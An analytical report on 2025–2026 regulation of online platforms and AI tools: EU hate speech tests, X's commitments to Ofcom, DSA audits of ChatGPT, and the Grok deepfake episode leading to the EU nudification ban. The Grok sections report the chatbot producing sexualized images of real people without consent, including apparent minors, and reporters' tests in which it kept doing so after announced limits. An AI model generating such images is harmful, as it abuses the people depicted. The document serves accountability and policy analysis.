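The first test under the revised code ran in November and December 2025. Five platforms received reports, and each reviewed most of them within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). Every platform except X disputed a significant share of cases or classified them as errors, often because the reporting groups had used the wrong channel. The Commission changed its method so much that the results are not comparable with earlier rounds.

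The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the groups, published its own figures for the same test. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives these rates, which leave out two of the groups:

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% |
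| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 36% |
| X | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | No figure |

Instagram was the fastest to review reports but removed far fewer posts than TikTok or Facebook. A company can do well on a speed target while leaving most of the reported posts online, rightly or wrongly.

YouTube's 20% is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that all five platforms met the target. INACH measured review times by the responses its groups received, and 74% of reports to YouTube got none. YouTube may have reviewed many of those reports without responding. An agreement with a time limit therefore has to specify what counts as a review and who records it.

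INACH also found that companies often limited who could see a post instead of removing it. X hid some posts only from users in particular countries, and Meta frequently made posts less visible. The groups could not always tell whether a post was gone everywhere or only in their own country. INACH considers geoblocking less effective than removal, but it may be all the law requires when a post is illegal in only one country. Reported removal rates are hard to interpret unless the company states how it counted these partial measures.

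### X's promises to Ofcom

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content. In December 2025 it began checking how the largest social media companies handled reports of hate and terrorism, and outside groups sent it examples of posts that had stayed online. On May 15, 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted a set of public commitments from X:

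- X will review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- It will review at least 85% of these reports within 48 hours, also measured over three months.
- It will consult experts about its reporting system, because some groups could not tell whether X had received their reports.
- It will block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it determines that a banned terrorist organization runs them.

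X also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The time limits cover only reports that users in the UK make through X's dedicated tool for illegal content.

If X received 1,000 reports in three months and reviewed 850 of them in 10 hours each, it could take an average of 103 hours, or more than four days, over each of the other 150 and still meet both time limits. A company that wanted to meet them with little effort could review the easy reports first and leave the difficult ones waiting. But it couldn't leave them indefinitely, because a few very long delays would raise the average review time above 24 hours.

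The 85% target is not especially demanding by the company's past standards. In the EU tests, Twitter reviewed about 96% of reports within 48 hours in late 2018, 85% in late 2019, 91% in 2021 and 83% in 2022. In late 2025, though, according to INACH, X reviewed only 58% within 48 hours, counting just the reports that got a response. The target may therefore require X to improve on its recent performance, although the UK and EU figures come from different reporting systems.

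Both targets concern the review of reports, not correct removal, so X would meet them if its reviewers rejected every report within an hour. Groups that welcomed the agreement still described the targets as removal targets. The head of Tech Against Terrorism praised "improved targets for removal times", and the director of Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred, referred to targets for takedowns.

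Speed is an attractive target because a company can measure it automatically. Checking whether X was right to keep a post requires someone to judge whether the post is illegal, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. But Ofcom could have asked for an independent check of a random sample of posts, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points.

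The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* points out that the promises are a negotiated commitment, not a settlement. Ofcom kept open a separate investigation into X that began after reports about sexualized images from the chatbot Grok. Ofcom's announcement of the commitments doesn't specify a penalty for missing a target.

### The first quarterly results

X submitted its first quarterly report in time for Ofcom's October 14, 2026 update, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X had met the agreed targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively the platform dealt with illegal posts.

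Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that average response times appeared to have improved since Ofcom gathered evidence earlier in the year, and that Ofcom planned to check X's data with its own tests. Ofcom had also heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping up its work with outside experts. Neither news report gives X's average review time or the share of reports it reviewed within 48 hours, so readers can't tell how comfortably X met the targets.

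Punto Informatico interprets Ofcom's doubts to mean that users were reposting the same material after X removed it. If that is right, faster review alone won't solve the problem. Another possibility is that X's reviewers quickly decided to leave illegal posts up. The two problems call for different remedies, and an average review time isn't enough to tell them apart.

X's results fit the pattern in the EU tests, where measured speed also indicated little about removal. They are weaker evidence that the targets drew effort away from careful decisions, an effect that theories of measured and unmeasured work would predict. To show that effect, Ofcom would need to know how accurate X's decisions were before May 2026 and whether their accuracy then fell.

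### The fight over monitoring data

A regulator that relies on a company's own summary learns only what the company chose to measure. In February 2026 Ofcom used its legal powers to demand more from Meta, TikTok and X, asking how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. All three challenged the demands in court, in one of the first such cases under the Online Safety Act. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their arguments at a hearing that began in early October.

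X called Ofcom's demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta said Ofcom wanted "wide-ranging and granular information" about seven Meta services without a clearly defined regulatory purpose. TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring system with its own safeguards.

Ofcom replied that it needed the information to judge whether the new law was working, and that it had narrowed its request before the demands took effect.

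TikTok's argument would probably limit Ofcom least, because Ofcom might still get similar data through the other system. Meta's would matter more, because a regulator that must identify a specific purpose for each figure will have difficulty finding problems it doesn't already suspect. But collecting detailed data from seven services costs money, and a demand with no limits could make companies produce figures that nobody uses.

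X promised its quarterly reports separately, so the case doesn't directly threaten them. But that promise covers only a few figures for one year. The number of users who saw a harmful post is also a useful check on review times. A post that reaches a million people in its first three hours may do most of its harm well before a 24-hour target expires, while an obscure post might do little harm in a week.

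The same problem would arise with a target for an AI model. A developer could report that its filter blocked 99% of the requests it recognized as attempts to get song lyrics. A regulator would need the underlying traffic, or its own tests, to find out how many attempts the filter didn't recognize.

### Binding commitments under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, a company under investigation can propose commitments. If the Commission finds them sufficient, it can make them legally binding and close that part of the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied misleading information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking a binding commitment, without first proving that the original conduct was illegal.

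In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments of this kind from AliExpress, a Chinese-owned online marketplace. They covered, among other things:

- finding illegal products, such as unsafe medicines and food supplements
- detecting hidden links, which sellers use to disguise banned products as harmless ones
- handling reports and complaints from users
- checking the identity of sellers
- giving researchers access to public data

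On the same day, the Commission provisionally found that AliExpress had also broken the DSA by failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. It criticized the company for not consistently applying its own penalties to sellers who repeatedly broke the rules. A company can therefore settle some parts of an investigation while contesting others.

The AliExpress commitments, as the Commission described them, mostly concern systems and procedures rather than a maximum share of illegal listings, so whether a system works well enough is open to dispute. In an earlier and much simpler case, TikTok made a binding commitment in 2024 to withdraw a rewards program from its TikTok Lite app in the EU and not bring it back. Anyone with the app could check whether TikTok had complied.

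An AI developer's guardrails are similar to AliExpress's product checks, because both have to catch most of a changing stream of material. A binding commitment would let a regulator impose a fine more quickly than an informal promise would, but someone would still have to define adequate performance.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens to audit

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's stricter rules for very large services, as reported in Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). These rules normally take effect four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they should start to apply to ChatGPT around the end of 2026.

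OpenAI will have to assess the serious risks its service creates in the EU, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. An auditor could check whether ChatGPT's guardrails let through too much illegal material and whether they block too many lawful answers. Yearly audits could also show whether a restriction remains in place when OpenAI replaces the model.

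The DSA gives auditors access to the data they need, which could include the results of OpenAI's internal tests and the settings of its filters. The Commission can also inspect a company's algorithms and demand explanations of them. If the auditor finds a failure, OpenAI will have a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

OpenAI must also publish the audit report, though it can leave out confidential information. The public may therefore learn that an auditor approved a filter but not how often the filter fails.

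OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. The DSA includes some protections, such as excluding firms that have recently done certain other work for the company and prohibiting fees that depend on the result. But it doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a shared fund.

The DSA regulates services, so an audit would focus on what ChatGPT does for its users. It would probably not cover other companies' products that use the same models through OpenAI's API. The act contains no general duty to remove data from a model's weights, and an auditor could accept an effective filter as a reasonable way to reduce a risk. If OpenAI had signed a code with a numerical target, an auditor would have a number to check, but OpenAI was not among the hate speech code's twelve signatories in April 2026.

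## What happened when governments demanded limits on Grok's images?

In January 2026, governments in Europe, Asia and North America objected to sexualized images of real people that users were making with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Within six days X, the social network that carries Grok, introduced three limits, each covering only some users, products or countries. Sexualized images then became much rarer in Grok's public posts on X, but testers could still get them from Grok elsewhere. The British, European and Californian investigations had produced no public decision by early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

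### How people were using Grok

People can use Grok on X by tagging its account, which replies publicly, or by chatting with it privately. Grok also has its own website and app, and an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" to the website that could generate adult content, including full nudity.

In late December, X users sent Grok's public account many requests to alter photos of women and children. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to a New York Times article among the hearing documents of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualized images, using a statistical model that also counted men and children. About 23,000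 images probably showed minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, collected 20,000 images that Grok's account posted between December 25 and January 1. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53% of them showed people in "minimal attire", and most of those people were women. Users had not needed to get around any safeguard, so there were almost no restrictions on this kind of image to begin with.

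### Three limits in six days

Musk at first put the responsibility on users. On January 3 he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate.

On January 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which xAI presented as a way to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. The British government objected that this simply made creating unlawful images a premium service.

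The figures from AI Forensics largely support that objection. Verified users, most of whom pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterward. If these users had carried on as before and nobody new had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. But subscribers could still make the same images, and anyone else could subscribe.

X announced two further limits late on January 14. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which lists the products each limit covers.

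| Date | Limit | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only subscribers can generate images | Grok on X | Subscribers; Grok's website and app |
| January 14 | Nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing | Grok's public account on X | Private chats; Grok's website and app |
| January 14 | Nobody can generate real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing where this is illegal | The public account and private chats on X | All other countries; Grok's website and app |

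X didn't say which countries the last limit covered, and the law was unsettled in many places. A Swedish privacy lawyer told Reuters that creating nude images was "really a grey zone", and Britain, which already banned sharing such images without consent, was still extending its law to cover making them (Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*). A block "where it's illegal" could therefore have applied in many countries or very few, depending on how X's lawyers read the law. Google, by contrast, states where its delistings apply, so outsiders can test them country by country.

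### What testers found afterward

The share of the public account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from 53% to below 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics. Most of that drop came before X's announcement late on January 14. X may have started blocking edits before the announcement, or the subscriber limit and bad publicity may have changed what people asked for.

Even a low share can mean many images. At the earlier rate of about 490,000 images a day, 10% would be 49,000 a day, although the subscriber limit had probably reduced the total by then.

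Grok's output in private use changed much less. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes two rounds of tests in which Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked Grok for sexualized images of themselves and their colleagues. Grok produced such images in 45 of 55 cases between January 14 and 16, and in 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, even though the reporters had told it in the second round that the people shown had not consented. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request from the reporters.

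The second round is better evidence of how Grok behaved after X's announcement, because the first began before it. The second round had 43 requests, so the true rate for requests like these was probably between about 53% and 79%. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, and xAI didn't tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between rounds.

The reporters agreed that the public account had stopped producing sexualized images on the earlier scale, so these results don't show that X broke its promise about that account. But the promise was narrow and left out much of what Grok could do. The rivals' refusals also show that xAI could have set far stricter limits on Grok with existing technology.

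Users could not easily tell when the restrictions had worked. Across both rounds, 24 requests produced no sexualized image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In other cases it gave no response, showed a generic error or returned a picture of somebody else. An outsider therefore could not measure the restrictions accurately by counting only refusals, which would miss some blocked requests, or by counting every failure to produce a sexualized image, which would include some ordinary faults.

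Grok's website and app produced more explicit material than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed politicians, and some showed people who appeared to be minors; the group reported those to French authorities. AI Forensics measured what people were making, not how often Grok refused them, so its finding isn't comparable with the Reuters rate.

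The news outlet Euronews made a single request on January 20, and Grok declined it. One refusal is little evidence of how reliably Grok refuses, since a system that fails on two thirds of requests would still refuse one in three. Grok's reply also described new blocks on images of real people in revealing clothing, but a chatbot's description of its own restrictions is weak evidence of what they are. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that xAI answered Euronews with an automated message that read "legacy media lies". Reuters received the same reply.

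The problem persisted into June. WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of women who had not consented, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Because the site hid dates and kept most creations private, WIRED could not estimate how common such images and videos were or how many users had made them after January. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, and X deleted some posts, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Removing these examples helps the women in them but doesn't change what the model will produce for other users.

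### Bans that ended with promises

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X told its regulator that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking against misuse. The Indonesian government called its decision conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

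Neither government is known to have set a maximum failure rate or published a test that Grok had to pass. Blocking Grok completely gave both governments more bargaining power than a complaint would have, but they lifted the blocks in exchange for measures that X described and largely controlled. Indonesia's condition helps only if somebody keeps testing Grok there, because otherwise the block would return only after new victims complained.

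Britain and the European Commission did not block Grok. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, welcomed the January 14 limits but said he was prepared to strengthen the law. The Commission said it would assess whether the changes worked and would use its full powers under the Digital Services Act if they didn't.

### The investigations in December 2026

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, separate from the commitments on hate and terrorist content that it accepted from X in May. On February 3, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on X like any other post. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that meets three conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't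 search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

Ofcom tested X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. It announced the tests in a public notice on February 17, so X knew roughly when to expect them. Companies also knew roughly when to expect the EU's hate speech tests.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the child-protection part without making a finding. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and X fixed the fault at once. Ofcom didn't directly connect this fault with the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that narrowing the case will help the rest of it move faster, and that Ofcom will give another update later in the year. If Ofcom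 finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue provisional findings, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on January 26. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) described it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* as a test of whether the law can be enforced at all. X must assess the serious risks of its service every year, but it did not assess Grok in any of its three published reports. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

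The outcome of the investigation may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. AI Forensics observed in January that the DSA did not cover Grok's website and apps, so X could restrict Grok on the social network while the same abilities remained available there. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to escape their duties by leaving products out of their reports.

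The January limits mostly covered the places that British and European platform law could reach. The company may have been responding to legal pressure, but it may also have limited X's public posts because the images spread fastest and drew the most complaints there.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on January 14 and then sent it a cease-and-desist letter. No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. In preliminary findings published around the beginning of June, Canada's privacy commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper protections from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked, InternetUA reports.

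Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. The financial risk of doing little became clearer in May 2026, when SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok.

One of the people suing is Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who says Grok generated sexualized images and an abusive video of her. She wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). A court that ordered xAI to prevent new images would have to decide how reliable the restriction must be. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Asato has asked the High Court for permanent safeguards.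 An order on those terms would also have to cover Grok's later models.

### What the EU ban requires

In January, lawyers told Reuters that the EU's AI Act had no rule against nude images of adults, only a duty to label deepfakes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added such a rule, which has applied since December 2, 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material.

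The rule for companies that put an AI system on the market depends on what the system is for. They may not offer one that is intended to make such material. They may not offer a general-purpose image generator either, if two conditions are both met:

- The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

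People and organizations that use an AI system break the law only if they use it to make the prohibited material, not if it produces such an image by accident.

Unlike the DSA, the ban applies to the AI system itself, so xAI can't avoid it by moving a feature from X to Grok's website. Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed a new law or only better enforcement of the old ones. This wider reach is a good reason to have the new law, although it will need enforcement too.

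However, the ban covers fewer kinds of images than xAI's own limits. The regulation excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Many of the bikini images that caused the outcry in January would therefore remain lawful under it, unless they showed children and met the separate definition of abuse material. Reuters didn't ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so most of the images in its count would probably also fall outside the ban. AI Forensics had argued against this kind of definition in January, giving the example of an AI image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

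### Is there a level left to negotiate?

EU law bans tools made to undress people in images without their consent, and an owner can't keep such a tool on the market by charging for it, reducing its output or promising to improve. For a general-purpose system such as Grok, compliance is still a matter of degree, because somebody has to decide what "reasonable and adequate" means.

According to guidance in the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The text gives no maximum failure rate.

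Suppose two image generators each receive 100,000 requests a month for prohibited images. One lets through 1%, producing 1,000 images, and the other lets through 0.1%, producing 100. The regulation doesn't specify an acceptable rate, but if most leading systems achieve 0.1%, the first generator's developer will struggle to show that its safeguards are state of the art. The required level can therefore rise as competitors improve, without any change to the law, or stay low if the whole industry performs badly.

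Companies don't have to remove the ability to make such images from the model's weights. The introduction says the ban shouldn't stop them from developing the technical capability. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and limits on use, so suppressing the ability can be enough. It also says corrections should take into account how a system is released, such as by publishing the weights.

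A company can't negotiate the standard privately with a victim, but it can try to influence it by commenting on the European Commission's draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. The ban applies in the meantime. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

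Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they have consent. Under the regulation, a tool intended for consensual images should collect and demonstrate consent reliably, and a box that anyone can tick is unlikely to meet that standard.

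It is hard to prove a violation from outside because a realistic test would mean uploading a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis used an AI-generated picture instead, and none of the ten sites rejected it for its content. But the ban protects identifiable people, so a site could claim it would have blocked a real person's photo. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators a full view of how the sites process uploads, or letting testers legally use photographs donated for the purpose.
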